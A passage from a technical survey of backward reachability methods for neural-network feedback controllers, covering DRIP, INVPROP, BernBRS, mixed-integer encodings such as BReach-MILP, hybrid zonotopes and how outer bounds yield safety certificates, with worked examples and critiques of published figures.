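Nested sets always converge to a limit, but the limit can be larger than P. Everett and colleagues leave the question of convergence to future work. Whether the limit equals P depends on the relaxation, as a controller from earlier shows. For the same machine with π(x) = −0.5 · max(0, x) and X_T = [−0.5, 1], P is [−0.5, 2]. With CROWN's rule, the first round returns [−1, 2]. Over [−1, 2], the rule again picks the lower line with slope 1, so the largest input it allows at x is still −0.5x, and the second round and all later rounds also return [−1, 2].

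Refinement can also stall because each set is replaced by a box. On the double integrator, Everett and colleagues added the refinement loop to the older method, which bounds P with LPs and reports a box. Five rounds per step improved the sets considerably, but further rounds didn't help. One possible reason can be seen in the linear system from the discussion of the wrapping effect, with u = −0.5p − v. CROWN's bounds are exact there from the start, so refinement cannot improve them, and all the error comes from using a box as the next target.

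### Polytopes without linear programs

DRIP's second change replaces the boxes. Write the target as the set of states that satisfy Hx⁺ ≤ h, with one row of H for each flat side, or facet. Earlier methods relax the controller and leave the dynamics to the LPs. DRIP relaxes the whole closed loop, from x to x⁺, and asks CROWN for a lower bound on each row of Hx⁺:

Mx + n ≤ Hx⁺ for every x in the current region.

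If x leads into the target, then Hx⁺ ≤ h, and so

Mx ≤ h − n.

These inequalities, together with those that describe the current region, already define the next polytope. The only LPs left are those for R̄.

The directions come from the target, so the shape doesn't have to be guessed. For the double integrator whose network outputs 0, the target's position facets become 4.5 ≤ p + v ≤ 5, the constraint that recovers P exactly. In the linear loop, two steps back, the facets give the true set, which has an area of 64. The smallest box around that set has an area of 440, and BReach-LP's box has an area of 760.

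Bounding a whole facet at once can also remove the error from bounding several inputs separately. If a facet depends only on the difference between the commands to two motors, and those commands are always the same, they cancel in the back-substitution before CROWN approximates anything.

Like the reversed version of the 2021 formula, this one checks each facet separately, so it can be looser than LPs that use the same relaxation. The gap shrinks as refinement narrows the range of possible inputs.

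### Relaxing over the corners

CROWN normally computes a neuron's limits over a box. If the current set is a slanted polytope, a box around it includes many of the states that the facets have just excluded. DRIP's third change avoids this by using the polytope's vertices. Every point of a bounded polytope is a weighted average of its vertices, with nonnegative weights that add up to one. Everett and colleagues therefore add a linear layer before the network to convert these weights into the state. The limits of a linear function over all such weights are its smallest and largest values at the vertices.

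In the linear loop, P₋₁ is a parallelogram with corners (−2, 5), (2, −1), (−2, 1) and (2, −5). Suppose a neuron receives the input p + v + 4. Over the box around P₋₁, this input ranges from −3 to 11, so CROWN has to approximate the neuron. At the four corners of P₋₁, the input equals 7, 5, 3 and 1, so the neuron is on throughout P₋₁ and CROWN treats it exactly.

The number of facets can grow quickly. If the target is a box and there are n state variables, the first set has 2n facets and each round adds up to 2n more. The next step back uses the resulting polytope as its target, so each of its rounds adds as many facets as that polytope has. With N rounds per step, the total after T steps is at most

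2n(1 + N + N² + … + Nᵀ).

For the double integrator with five rounds, the region is described by 24 inequalities after one step, 124 after two and 15,624 after five, though many of them may be redundant. In two dimensions a polygon has as many corners as sides, but in higher dimensions the corners can far outnumber the facets. A system with six state variables can have 72 facets after one step of five rounds, and a six-dimensional polytope with 72 facets can have more than 50,000 corners, each of which adds a neuron to the extra layer.

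Everett and colleagues offer a variant, DRIP-HPoly, that keeps the polytopes but relaxes the network over a box around each one, so it never computes their corners. They also suggest enclosing each polytope in a simpler one with a fixed number of facets. They did not need this in their experiments, but those had only two state variables.

### What refinement gained

Each change improved the bounds on the double integrator over five steps. Polytopes with five rounds gave almost perfect bounds for the first three steps back and slightly loose ones for the last two, which relaxing over the corners then tightened. The final error was 371 times smaller than BReach-LP's, at a similar runtime of about 0.3 seconds and without any cells.

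In their introduction, Everett and colleagues describe this as bounds that are 371 times tighter, but it is the error, the excess area divided by the true area, that fell by this factor. If the error fell from 37.1 to 0.1, for example, the set would shrink by a factor of about 35. Unlike the measure of Rober and colleagues, this one also counts the error from approximating the set with a box, so a method that reports boxes can reach zero error only if the true set is a box. The comparison is also with BReach-LP, the simplest of the earlier methods, whose error ReBReach-LP had already cut about eightfold by its own measure.

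A cleaner test of the refinement loop comes from Akinwande and colleagues, who extended it to nonlinear machines and ran their method with and without it. They start from the operating region, encode the network with binary variables, and stop when a round shrinks the volume by less than about 1 per cent or after ten rounds. For the smallest network on each benchmark, five steps back, they report:

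| Machine | Volume without refinement | Volume with refinement | Time without (s) | Time with (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart | 0.167 | 0.042 | 1.6 | 5.2 |
| Car | 151 | 40 | 61 | 1,898 |
| Aircraft attitude | 25,700 | 125 | 78 | 1,166 |

On the cart, refinement brings the volume below 0.144, the value from the journal paper's method. It helps most on the aircraft, which has six state variables, where it reduces the volume by a factor of about 200. On the car, it multiplies the runtime by 31 but shrinks the set by less than a factor of four.

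### INVPROP: using the target inside the network

DRIP tightens the limits on inner neurons only by shrinking the set of states. Kotha, Brix and colleagues (2023) introduced INVPROP in *Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages*. This algorithm tightens the limits directly, by computing the range of each neuron's input over only those states in the region that reach the target.

They illustrate the difference with a small network,

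f(x) = max(0, x) + max(0, x + 1),

whose input x lies between −2 and 2 and whose output must lie between 1 and 1.02. The first neuron receives x. The layers before it limit its input to [−2, 2], and the layers after it, taken alone, only require it to be at most 1.02. Using both together gives [0, 0.01], because the output is below 1 for every negative x and equals 2x + 1 otherwise.

To use both in a calculation, INVPROP moves the target from the constraints into the objective. Let q(x) be the quantity to bound from below, which may be a state variable or the input of an inner neuron. For a state in P, no entry of Hx⁺ − h is positive. So for any row γ of weights that are zero or more,

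q(x) + γ(Hx⁺ − h) ≤ q(x).

The minimum of the left-hand side over the whole region is therefore a lower bound on q over P. Finding this minimum no longer requires checking whether a state reaches the target, so it is an ordinary problem of bounding a function of the network, which back-substitution can handle. The weights in γ are dual variables, or Lagrange multipliers, that penalise violations of each of the target's conditions.

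In the scalar example, bounding x from below needs only the condition x⁺ ≥ 0, so the objective is x − γx⁺. Over R̄ = [−1, 2], the ReLU's upper line gives x⁺ ≤ x + (x + 1)/3, and hence

x − γx⁺ ≥ (1 − 4γ/3)x − γ/3.

The smallest value of the right-hand side on [−1, 2] depends on γ:

| γ | Lower bound on x |
|---|---|
| 0 | −1 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 0.75 | −0.25 |
| 1 | −1 |

All four bounds are valid. With γ = 0, the bound doesn't depend on the target and is just the edge of the region. The best choice, γ = 0.75, gives −1/4, the same bound as the LPs.

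A second set of dual variables, α, gives the slopes of the lower lines. Each ReLU that can switch has its own slope between 0 and 1, which INVPROP chooses together with γ instead of following CROWN's area rule. This removes the stall in the example with π(x) = −0.5 · max(0, x) and X_T = [−0.5, 1], where the objective is x − γ(x⁺ + 0.5). With slope 0 and γ = 1, its minimum is −0.5, the exact lower end of P. CROWN's rule picks slope 1, which gives a minimum of at most −1 for every γ.

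For an inner neuron, the back-substitution starts at the output with the coefficients γH. At that neuron, it adds 1 to the neuron's coefficient, then continues to the state. Kotha and colleagues use separate values of α and γ for every lower and upper limit and improve them by gradient ascent. Since any permitted values give a valid bound, stopping early can only make the bound looser. At the best values, the bound equals the optimum of an LP that constrains every ReLU by its upper line and both lower lines. INVPROP doesn't need to solve that LP, and its gradient steps run well on graphics processors.

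The two-layer controller π(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − max(0, x)) shows the effect on an inner neuron. The second neuron receives z₂ = 1 − h₁, where h₁ = max(0, x). Over R̄ = [−1, 2], z₂ ranges from −1 to 1, so the neuron can be on or off. But z₂ is low only when x is large, and then the machine overshoots the target [0, 1]. Adding the constraint x⁺ ≤ 1 raises the smallest z₂ that the relaxed network allows to 0. The neuron is therefore on for every state that can reach the target, and it needs no approximation. The upper end of the bound on P drops from 2/3 to its exact value of 0.5 without any change to the starting region.

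Ordinary CROWN can compute every neuron's limits in one pass from the first layer to the last, because they depend only on earlier layers. INVPROP's limits also depend on later layers, so Kotha and colleagues start with limits that are quick to compute, tighten them from the last hidden layer back to the input, and repeat until the bounds on the state stop improving. On the double integrator ten steps back, these repetitions narrowed the range of inner neurons by a factor of about 100 and shrank the final set by a factor of about 10,000.

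INVPROP does not use the control limits to find its first region, but it still needs a region. The last step in computing each bound is to minimize a linear function over a box of states by evaluating it at a corner. Without a box, the function has no minimum unless its slope is zero.

### The comparison with ReBReach-LP

Kotha and colleagues look several steps back by stacking copies of the closed loop into one long network. Ten steps of the double integrator become a network of 21 layers whose output must lie in the original target. They reuse the neuron limits from the nine-step calculation for the last nine steps, which is valid because those steps must reach the same target. No intermediate box replaces the target, so errors do not build up as they do in BReach-LP. ReBReach-LP also requires the path to end in the original target, but it relaxes the network over boxes from its first pass,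 which grow looser with every step.

| Ten steps back | ReBReach-LP | INVPROP |
|---|---|---|
| Area of the bound divided by area of the true set | 4,021.47 | 1.46 |
| Time (s) | 42.86 | 17.89 |
| Region split into cells | yes | no |

The bound is about 2,750 times tighter and took less than half the time to compute. Both methods ran on CPUs in this test, so the speedup isn't due to GPUs.

The set-up favours INVPROP because INVPROP returns a polygon with up to 40 sides, while ReBReach-LP returns a box, and the measure counts every part of the box outside the slanted true set as error. This probably explains only a small part of the gap, since in the linear loop the smallest box containing the true set has at most seven times its area over the first three steps. The areas are estimates from a million random points. If those points covered all of ReBReach-LP's box, only about 250 fell in the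 true set, which makes the larger ratio uncertain by at least 6 per cent.

The choice of baseline matters more. The comparison leaves out HyBReach-LP+, which splits the target as well as the region and had brought the error close to zero over five steps. It also leaves out DRIP, whose code became numerically unstable over ten steps. Kotha and colleagues say that preliminary tests favoured INVPROP over DRIP too, but give no figures. The table shows that INVPROP stays tight over ten steps, but not how much of its lead would remain against the best of the earlier methods.

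A second test used the quadrotor with six state variables and compared boxes around the three position variables, so neither method gained from its choice of shape. ReBReach-LP's box had a volume of 64 without cells and 0.064 with 15,625 cells. INVPROP's box had a volume of 0.0000249 and took 214 seconds to compute, compared with 662 seconds for ReBReach-LP. The paper's text reports an improvement by a factor of 257, but these volumes imply 2,570, so one of the figures is off by a factor of ten.

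The volumes are also surprisingly small. The obstacle spans 2 in every position and velocity coordinate, and by the fixed-point argument every state in it has a predecessor if the operating region excludes none. With inputs between −1 and 1, any box around those predecessors would have a volume of at least 27 in the position coordinates. The published volumes can be right only if the inputs have a much wider range or the operating region excludes most predecessors.

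Kotha and colleagues also compared INVPROP with an exact mixed-integer encoding, on a classifier with two inputs whose accepted region is not convex. The exact encoding took 1,562 seconds and gave a set with 1.47 times the true area. INVPROP took 4 seconds and gave a set with 4.39 times the true area. When they split the input space into four cells, INVPROP took 12 seconds and the ratio fell to 1.14. A single convex set containing the region must also cover its dents and gaps, even when the network is encoded exactly, but a union of four convex sets can fit the region more closely.

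### Bernstein activations

INVPROP's formulas, like the triangle around each ReLU, assume ReLU networks. BernBRS, the algorithm that Albool and Shoukry tested on image classifiers, works on networks in which each neuron applies a polynomial of degree n over a fixed interval [ℓ, u]. The polynomial is defined by n + 1 learned numbers c₀, …, cₙ, called Bernstein coefficients. They are useful because the polynomial stays between the smallest and largest of them on [ℓ, u], and because a short exact calculation converts them into the coefficients for any smaller interval.

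To bound a neuron, BernBRS draws the line through the curve's two end points and subtracts it from the coefficients. Adding the smallest difference to the line gives a lower bound on the curve, and adding the largest gives a parallel upper bound. For z² on [−1, 1], the coefficients are 1, −1 and 1, the line is flat, and the bounds are 2 apart. On [−1, 0], the coefficients are 1, 0 and 0, and the bounds are 0.5 apart. Halving the interval cuts the gap to a quarter, whereas for a ReLU that still switches at the middle of the smaller interval, it only halves the gap.

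BernBRS sends the target's constraints back through the network, as INVPROP does, but with intervals instead of dual variables. If a sum of neurons must stay below some limit, BernBRS bounds each neuron by subtracting the smallest possible values of the others from that limit. If the neuron's polynomial is monotonic, BernBRS inverts it by bisection to bound the neuron's input. It continues back to the box of states, then bounds the network again over the smaller box. This is the same loop as in DRIP, with the inner neurons included.

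Intervals take little compute but don't capture how neurons depend on each other. The interval method also works for ReLUs, so INVPROP's small example can show how much this loosens the bounds. The first pass narrows x from [−2, 2] to [−2, 0.02], and the second narrows it to [−0.02, 0.02], where it stops. The true range is [0, 0.01]. The interval method treats the two neurons as independent, although both depend on x. BernBRS compensates by using linear bounds on the whole network and splitting inputs and neurons.

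Unlike DRIP and INVPROP, BernBRS returns an inner bound as well as an outer one. Albool and Shoukry ran it 859 times on random networks with two inputs, where a fine grid can approximate the true set, and found no point that violated either bound. For some networks, the inner set covered at least 97 per cent of the true set, and the true set made up at least 98 per cent of the outer one. Wider and deeper networks needed far more pieces, up to 32,000, to reach 90 per cent on both measures.

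The test closest to a neural feedback loop used HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot with 17 state variables, 6 inputs and a controller of 128 Bernstein neurons. Albool and Shoukry took five recorded falls and asked which states up to 20 steps earlier lead to the robot pitching over. Like Kotha and colleagues, they merged all the steps into one network, which had up to 40 layers and 3,360 neurons. A Bernstein polynomial can reproduce a straight line exactly, so the neurons that only carry the state from one step to the next add no error. The 200 runs took 12.4 hours of graphics-processor time. The bounds apply to a linear approximation of the robot along each recorded path, not to the simulator.

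BernBRS still needs a bounded box of inputs to start from, and its polynomials have valid bounds only on the intervals chosen for each neuron. For HalfCheetah, Albool and Shoukry drew the boxes around the recorded states, with half-widths of up to 0.16 radians in pitch and 1.6 metres per second in forward speed. The analysis therefore covers only states near a known fall and leaves out states elsewhere from which the robot would also fall. They did not compare BernBRS with INVPROP because INVPROP's published version does not handle Bernstein activations. No experiment yet shows which of the two ways of using the target is tighter on the same controller.

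## Encoding the controller exactly with binary variables: BReach-MILP

Cells, refinement and dual variables all tighten the inequalities around the network, but a gap can remain wherever a ReLU may switch. Binary variables close this gap because a ReLU has two linear pieces, and a variable that is either 0 or 1 can indicate which piece applies. BReach-MILP, the algorithm for nonlinear dynamics in the journal paper by Rober and colleagues, encodes the network this way.

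### Four inequalities for each ReLU

Let z be the input of a ReLU and y = max(0, z) its output. Suppose that z stays between the limits z₋ < 0 and z₊ > 0 over the region of interest. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, describe the neuron with one binary variable δ and four inequalities:

y ≥ 0,

y ≥ z,

y ≤ z₊δ,

y ≤ z − z₋(1 − δ).

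Setting δ = 1 turns the last inequality into y ≤ z. Together with y ≥ z, this gives y = z, and y ≥ 0 then allows only inputs z ≥ 0. The third inequality becomes y ≤ z₊, which holds anyway. Setting δ = 0 turns the third inequality into y ≤ 0, so y = 0, and y ≥ z allows only inputs z ≤ 0. The last inequality becomes z ≥ z₋, which also holds anyway. So δ indicates whether the neuron is on (δ = 1) or off (δ = 0), and the output y is correct in both cases.

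A neuron whose limits have the same sign can't switch and needs no binary variable. The rest of the network consists of linear equations, so the whole controller becomes a set of linear constraints with one binary variable for each undecided neuron. The two ReLUs that clip each control input to the actuator's limits are also encoded exactly. Schwan, Jones and Kuhn (2022) note in *Stability Verification of Neural Network Controllers using Mixed-Integer Programming* that the encoding extends to other piecewise linear activations, such as leaky ReLU. It doesn't extend to tanh, which isn't piecewise linear.

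In the scalar example, with x⁺ = x + u, X_T = [0, 1] and π(x) = 0.5 · max(0, x), the neuron's input is x and R̄ = [−1, 2]. The next state has to satisfy 0 ≤ x + 0.5y ≤ 1. There are two cases:

- If δ = 0, then y = 0 and x ≤ 0. The next state is x itself, so only x = 0 qualifies.
- If δ = 1, then y = x and x ≥ 0. The next state is 1.5x, so x lies between 0 and 2/3.

The smallest x over both cases is 0 and the largest is 2/3, so the answer is [0, 2/3], which is exactly P. BReach-LP returned [−1/4, 2/3].

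### The triangle relaxation

If δ may take any value between 0 and 1, the program becomes an LP. The third inequality then requires δ ≥ y/z₊, and the fourth requires δ ≤ (z − z₋ − y)/|z₋|. A suitable δ exists only if

y ≤ z₊(z − z₋) / (z₊ − z₋),

which is the upper line that CROWN uses. Together with y ≥ 0 and y ≥ z, it encloses a triangle with corners (z₋, 0), (0, 0) and (z₊, z₊). No smaller convex set contains the ReLU's graph between these limits.

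CROWN uses the same upper line but only one lower line for each neuron. This lets back-substitution eliminate the neurons, so the LPs contain only states and control inputs. An LP with triangles keeps both lower lines but needs extra variables for every undecided neuron. The second lower line can tighten the bounds. For π(x) = −0.5 · max(0, x) and X_T = [−0.5, 1], CROWN's rule gave [−1, 2], while the triangle gives [−0.5, 2], which is exactly P.

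With more than one neuron, even the triangles leave a gap that no convex description can close. The two-layer controller π(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − max(0, x)), again with X_T = [0, 1] and R̄ = [−1, 2], shows each level of tightness. The triangles here use the correct limits −1 and 1 for the second neuron:

| Description of the network | Bound on P |
|---|---|
| CROWN's linear bounds | [−0.4, 0.8] |
| A triangle for each neuron | [−0.4, 2/3] |
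| Smallest convex set around the whole network's graph | [−1/3, 2/3] |
| Binary variables | [0, 0.5] |

Only the last row equals P. The second and third rows differ because the triangles allow inputs up to 2(x + 1)/3, while the smallest convex set allows them only up to (x + 1)/2. Schwan and colleagues note this difference for ReLU networks in general.

A single neuron can have a similar gap if it receives several state variables. Suppose z = x₁ + x₂, with both variables between −1 and 1. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1, the neuron outputs 0, but the triangle allows any output up to 1. Adding y ≤ 1 + x₁ and y ≤ 1 + x₂ removes the error at that point. *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks* (2018) gives a complete set of such inequalities for one neuron, but their number grows exponentially with the number of inputs. These inequalities don't change the mixed-integer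 program's answer, which is already exact, but they can help the solver find it sooner.

### Loose limits cost time

The limits z₋ and z₊ appear in the inequalities, so the binary encoding also needs a bounded region that contains P, and R̄ again provides one. Here, however, too large a region does not loosen the answer. If the neuron in the scalar example has the limits −100 and 200 instead of −1 and 2, both cases give the same results as before, so the answer is still [0, 2/3].

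Limits that are too narrow can exclude states from which the controller reaches the unsafe set. With z₊ = 0.5, the case δ = 1 would require x = y ≤ 0.5, so the program would return [0, 0.5] and miss every state between 0.5 and 2/3. *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour* (2019), which applies the encoding to power systems, therefore recommends making the limits as narrow as possible without ever constraining the neuron.

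Narrow limits save time because the solver starts from the triangles. In the scalar example, the triangle for the limits −1 and 2 gives x ≥ −1/4, while the triangle for −10 and 10 gives only x ≥ −1, the edge of R̄, so the solver has more values of x to rule out.

Tjeng and colleagues measured the effect on a classifier of handwritten digits. They asked whether changing each pixel by at most 0.1 could change the classifier's answer. With limits computed for those small changes, the main program took 0.08 seconds on average. With limits computed for all possible images, it took 56 seconds, and the average number of LPs in the search rose from about 2 to about 650.

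Computing narrow limits also takes time. Their method starts with interval arithmetic, which is fast but loose, and solves LPs for tighter limits only if a neuron's sign is still undecided, because tighter limits don't help once a neuron is known to be always on or always off. Skipping the unnecessary LPs reduced the average time spent on limits from 7.7 to 3.4 seconds.

Very loose limits can also make the answer inaccurate, because solvers work with rounded numbers. If z₊ is a million and the solver accepts δ = 0.00001 as zero, the inequality y ≤ z₊δ lets a neuron that should be off output as much as 10.

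### What the answer is exact about

For linear dynamics, the program's constraints describe P exactly. BReach-MILP computes only the smallest and largest value of each state variable over P, so it returns the tightest box around P rather than P itself. When the double integrator's network outputs 0, for example, this box has twice the area of P.

P can also have gaps. For the scalar machine with π(x) = −3 · max(0, x) and an actuator limited to [−1, 1], P is {0} ∪ [1, 2]. An exact encoding of the controller and the actuator returns [0, 2], which includes x = 0.5, although that state moves to −0.5 and misses the target. Cutting R̄ = [−1, 2] into two cells at 0.5 helps here as well, because the encoding then returns {0} for one cell and [1, 2] for the other, and their union is P.

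### Branch and bound

Solvers usually handle mixed-integer programs by branch and bound. In the scalar example, the solver first minimizes x over the triangle relaxation and gets x = −1/4 with δ = 1/4. Since δ must be 0 or 1, the solver then creates a branch for each value. Each branch is an LP with a minimum of 0, so the smallest x is 0.

With more neurons, the branches split again. The solver drops a branch if its LP has no solution, or if the LP's optimal value is no better than that of the best state found so far. In the worst case it can drop very few branches, and k undecided neurons lead to 2ᵏ combinations. Better software can't remove this risk entirely. *Identifying Critical Neurons in ANN Architectures using Mixed Integer Programming* (2020) notes that integer programs are NP-hard even when all their variables are binary, and every known general method for NP-hard problems can take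 exponentially long.

Most real problems are far from the worst case, and the total number of neurons is a poor guide to their difficulty. These are averages from the digit classifiers of Tjeng and colleagues:

| Classifier | ReLUs | Undecided ReLUs | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller network, trained to have a provable error bound | 4,804 | 121 | 3.5 |
| Same architecture, trained on adversarial examples | 4,804 | 546 | 136 |
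| Larger network, trained to have a provable error bound | 48,064 | 312 | 46 |

The larger network has ten times as many neurons as the one in the second row but takes a third of the time, because its training leaves few of them undecided. Other factors also affect the time. A fourth network, with 298 undecided neurons, took 312 seconds.

Controllers are much smaller than these classifiers, but their input regions are wider. Changing each pixel by 0.1 leaves most of a classifier's neurons fixed on or off. R̄ may be several units wide in every state variable, so a larger share of a controller's neurons can switch inside it.

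### Stopping the solver early

While searching for the smallest value of x, the solver tracks the smallest x among the states it has found in P, which is an upper bound on the true minimum. It also tracks the smallest LP value among the branches still open. The true minimum can't be lower than this value unless the solver has already found that minimum. The smaller of the two tracked values is therefore always a certified lower bound.

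An outer bound must use the certified bound. If the solver stops after the first LP in the scalar example, −1/4 is a valid lower side for the box. If the solver has also found the state x = 0.3 in P, using 0.3 as the lower side would leave out every state from 0 up to 0.3. For the largest value of x, the certified bound lies above the true maximum and gives the upper side.

A time limit therefore makes the box larger but not wrong. In the FABRIC paper's outer-bound experiments, Akinwande and colleagues gave each solver call 900 seconds and reported certified bounds. Using the certified bound is sensible even when the solver finishes, because solvers normally stop once the best solution found and the certified bound agree to within a small tolerance.

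### Nonlinear dynamics

Binary variables can also describe approximations of nonlinear dynamics. BReach-MILP gets these approximations from the algorithm that Sidrane and colleagues developed for forward analysis in *OVERT* (2021). The algorithm rewrites the dynamics as a chain of linear operations and nonlinear functions of one variable. For instance, a product vw equals ((v + w)² − (v − w)²)/4, which contains only linear operations and squares. The algorithm then encloses each nonlinear function between piecewise-linear upper and lower bounds.

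For a machine x⁺ = p(x, u), Rober and colleagues compute one step back as follows:

1. Run OVERT on p over the whole operating region X and the control limits U.
2. Bound R, leaving the input free within U. This takes two mixed-integer programs per state variable and gives the box R̄.
3. Run OVERT again over R̄, where it can enclose the dynamics more tightly or with fewer pieces.
4. Encode the network exactly over R̄ and connect its output to the enclosed dynamics.
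5. Minimise and maximise each state variable with two more mixed-integer programs. The results are the sides of P̄.

For a further step back, P̄ becomes the target and steps 2 to 5 start again.

The box contains P by the same argument as for the LPs, because OVERT's enclosure always contains the real next state. The enclosure may also contain other next states, which makes the box looser.

A one-dimensional system shows the benefit of running OVERT a second time. Let x⁺ = x² + u, with X = [−4, 4], X_T = [0, 1] and the controller π(x) = 0.5 · max(0, x). Its outputs over X lie between 0 and 2, so U = [0, 2] is valid. The true set is P = [−1, 0.78].

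Suppose that the analyst replaces x² by a variable s that lies above the tangents at −2, 0 and 2 and below the chords from −4 to 0 and from 0 to 4. The bounds are

max(0, 4|x| − 4) ≤ s ≤ 4|x|.

The states that satisfy s ≤ 4|x| do not form a convex region, so encoding this condition requires a binary variable even without the network. Step 2 therefore needs mixed-integer programs, while LPs are enough for a linear machine.

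With u = 0 and the smallest permitted s, the next state is at most 1 as long as |x| ≤ 1.25, so R̄ = [−1.25, 1.25]. Repeating the same construction over this smaller interval, with tangents at −0.625, 0 and 0.625, gives s ≥ 1.25|x| − 0.39. The network outputs 0 for negative x and 0.5x for positive x, and the final programs return

P̄ = [−1.11, 0.79].

If the analyst had kept the bounds from step 1, the answer would have been [−1.25, 1.11]. All the remaining error comes from the enclosure of x², and using more pieces in that enclosure would reduce it.

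For this reason, improving the network's description is not always the best use of time. The errors in BReach-MILP come from the dynamics and from reporting results as boxes, and both can build up over several steps, as in BReach-LP. Rober and colleagues also tried joint constraints at every third step, which tightened the boxes but made the programs harder to solve.

### A ground robot that turns the wrong way

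Their main test of BReach-MILP is a robot that moves on a plane. At each step its controller chooses a speed v and a heading θ:

p_x⁺ = p_x + v cos θ, p_y⁺ = p_y + v sin θ.

The obstacle is a square around the origin, and the robot starts to the left of it. Rober and colleagues trained a network with three hidden layers of ten ReLUs to imitate a rule that steers the robot around the square, upwards if the robot is above the horizontal axis and downwards if it is below. None of the boxes they computed for nine steps back touched the starting region, so the robot can't hit the obstacle from there within nine steps.

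However, the boxes unexpectedly moved further to the right with every step, as if a robot that had already passed the obstacle could turn round and drive back into it. For a linear version of the robot, whose controller outputs horizontal and vertical velocities, the boxes had stayed close to the obstacle.

Loose bounds might have produced such boxes, so Rober and colleagues simulated the robot from states in the first box. They found some states near the horizontal axis from which the robot drives left into the obstacle.

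They traced the fault to representing the heading as an angle between 0 and 2π. Both ends of that range point right. To the right of the obstacle, the rule gives a heading slightly above 0 just above the axis and slightly below 2π just below it, so nearly identical directions have very different values. A ReLU network is continuous, so its output has to pass through every value in between, including π, which points left. The velocity controller doesn't have this problem, because the velocity halfway between two that point right also points right.

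If the heading had been written as an angle between −π and π, the fault would have been to the left of the obstacle. The network's output there would have to pass through 0 between an upward and a downward heading, and a heading of 0 points straight at the obstacle. Rober and colleagues conclude that the sets would then have grown leftwards into the starting region and that the system would have been unsafe. The successful result for nine steps therefore depended on an arbitrary choice of angles. Simulating only trajectories from the starting region would not have revealed this, because the faulty states are on the other side of the obstacle.

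### Disturbances and larger systems

Two papers from 2026 use the same kind of program for machines with disturbances. In *A New Strategy for Verifying Reach-Avoid Specifications in Neural Feedback Systems* and in the FABRIC paper, the next state is

x⁺ = x + (f(x) + π(x) + ε) · Δt,

where Δt is the length of a step and ε is a disturbance from a known set. The solver may choose ε freely within that set, so the box contains every state from which some disturbance leads into the target.

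Adding a disturbance between −0.1 and 0.1 to the next state in the scalar example widens the backward set from [0, 2/3] to about [−0.1, 0.73]. Only the states between about 0.07 and 0.6 reach the target under every disturbance. If the target is an obstacle, the larger set is the right one, because states that reach the obstacle under only some disturbances are also dangerous. The earlier of the two papers defines its backward set as the smaller one, which leaves out those states, although its program includes them. The FABRIC paper corrects the definition by giving the two sets separate names.

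FABRIC also encloses the dynamics differently from BReach-MILP, which uses OVERT to break a function of several variables into functions of one variable. FABRIC instead places points in the state space, joins them into triangles or their higher-dimensional equivalents, and bounds the function above and below at each corner. The function's graph then lies inside a union of polyhedra, and binary variables select among them. Akinwande and colleagues describe this enclosure as less precise than OVERT's but easier to scale.

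Their timings suggest that the network does not account for most of the computing time in these problems. They trained three controllers for each machine, the largest with four times as many neurons as the smallest. Over five steps without refinement, the time rose from 1.6 seconds with the smallest controller to 2.5 with the largest for the cart, from 61 to 101 seconds for the car, and from 78 to 146 seconds for the aircraft. The time less than doubled in every case, although the worst-case number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of neurons. The cart has four state variables and the aircraft has six, so these results are little evidence of how the method would perform on machines with many more.

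### Inner bounds from the same encoding

The encoding can also provide inner bounds on the set of states that reach a goal. *BURNS* (Sidrane and Tumova, 2025) takes a state that reaches the goal and uses a mixed-integer program to find the nearest state that may miss it. Every state closer than that must reach the goal. The idea comes from tests of image classifiers, which look for the smallest change to an image that alters its label.

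In the scalar example, with [0, 1] as the goal, the nearest failures to x = 0.2 lie just below 0. All states less than 0.2 from x = 0.2, those between 0 and 0.4, therefore reach the goal. Starting from x = 1/3 gives all of P except its end points. The size of the inner bound thus depends on the starting state, and a union of several such sets can cover more of P. The inner bound also remains valid when nonlinear dynamics are enclosed, because the extra next states can only bring the nearest possible failure closer.

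Finding the starting states is the difficult part in higher dimensions. Akinwande and colleagues wrote their own version of BURNS and compared it with methods that look for starting states only inside an outer bound. For the cart with the smallest controller, BURNS returned an inner set 1.7 times as large as their best method's, but took 33 seconds instead of 9. For the car and the aircraft, their methods returned usable sets but BURNS did not, even with up to 50 million samples for the aircraft. A tight outer bound is therefore useful for goals too, because it narrows the search for an inner bound.

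*Goal-Reaching Control Synthesis for Neural Network Control Systems via Backward Reachability* (Zhang, Winn and colleagues, 2025) computes inner bounds for nonlinear machines. It represents the network's input-output graph as a union of constrained zonotopes, which are convex sets with flat sides, rather than first reducing the network to a single convex set. It then uses the bounds to plan control sequences that reach a goal.

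### Keeping the binary variables in the answer

BReach-MILP uses its binary variables to compute a box and then discards them. A hybrid zonotope keeps them. It is a set of the form

{ c + Gξ + Hη : Mξ + Nη = d },

where each entry of ξ may take any value between −1 and 1 and each entry of η is either −1 or 1. The vector c is the centre, the matrices G and H turn the two kinds of factors into movements away from it, and the equation restricts which combinations are allowed. Each choice of η gives one convex piece or nothing, so the whole set can have gaps and dents. One binary factor is enough to describe {0} ∪ [1, 2], for which a box would give [0, 2].

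For a ReLU, the value of the binary factor determines whether the flat or the sloping part of the graph applies. Zhang and colleagues join these descriptions layer by layer, combine them with linear dynamics and a target, and obtain a formula for the exact P without solving an optimisation problem. The result can be used directly as the next target without first being enclosed in a box, which avoids the wrapping effect.

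The drawback is that every step adds another copy of the network's binary factors. With box-shaped X and X_T, five steps of the double integrator need 50 binary factors, and a mixed-integer program that finds how far the set extends has to include them all. *Hybrid Zonotope Based Backward Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Systems* (2024) extends the approach to nonlinear system models. Zhang and colleagues had suggested doing this with piecewise linear bounds on the dynamics, as in OVERT. Using those bounds would make the sets outer bounds again.

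## From a one-step bound to a safety certificate

An analyst can turn an outer bound on P into a safety guarantee by comparing it with either the machine's possible starting states or the target.

To check the first τ steps, let X₀ be the set of possible starting states, none of them in the target, and compute the bounds P̄₋₁, …, P̄₋τ. If X₀ overlaps none of these bounds, the machine is not in the target at any step from 1 to τ, because any run that starts in X₀ and is in the target at step k must start in P₋ₖ, which P̄₋ₖ contains. The certificate does not cover steps after τ.

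One bound can cover all time, without a starting set. If P̄₋₁ ⊆ X_T, no state outside the target can ever enter it. Any state x in the operating region X that moves into X_T belongs to P by definition, so it lies in P̄₋₁ and hence already in X_T. Every state of X outside the target therefore has a successor outside the target. The same argument applies to that successor and to each later state, as long as the machine stays in X.

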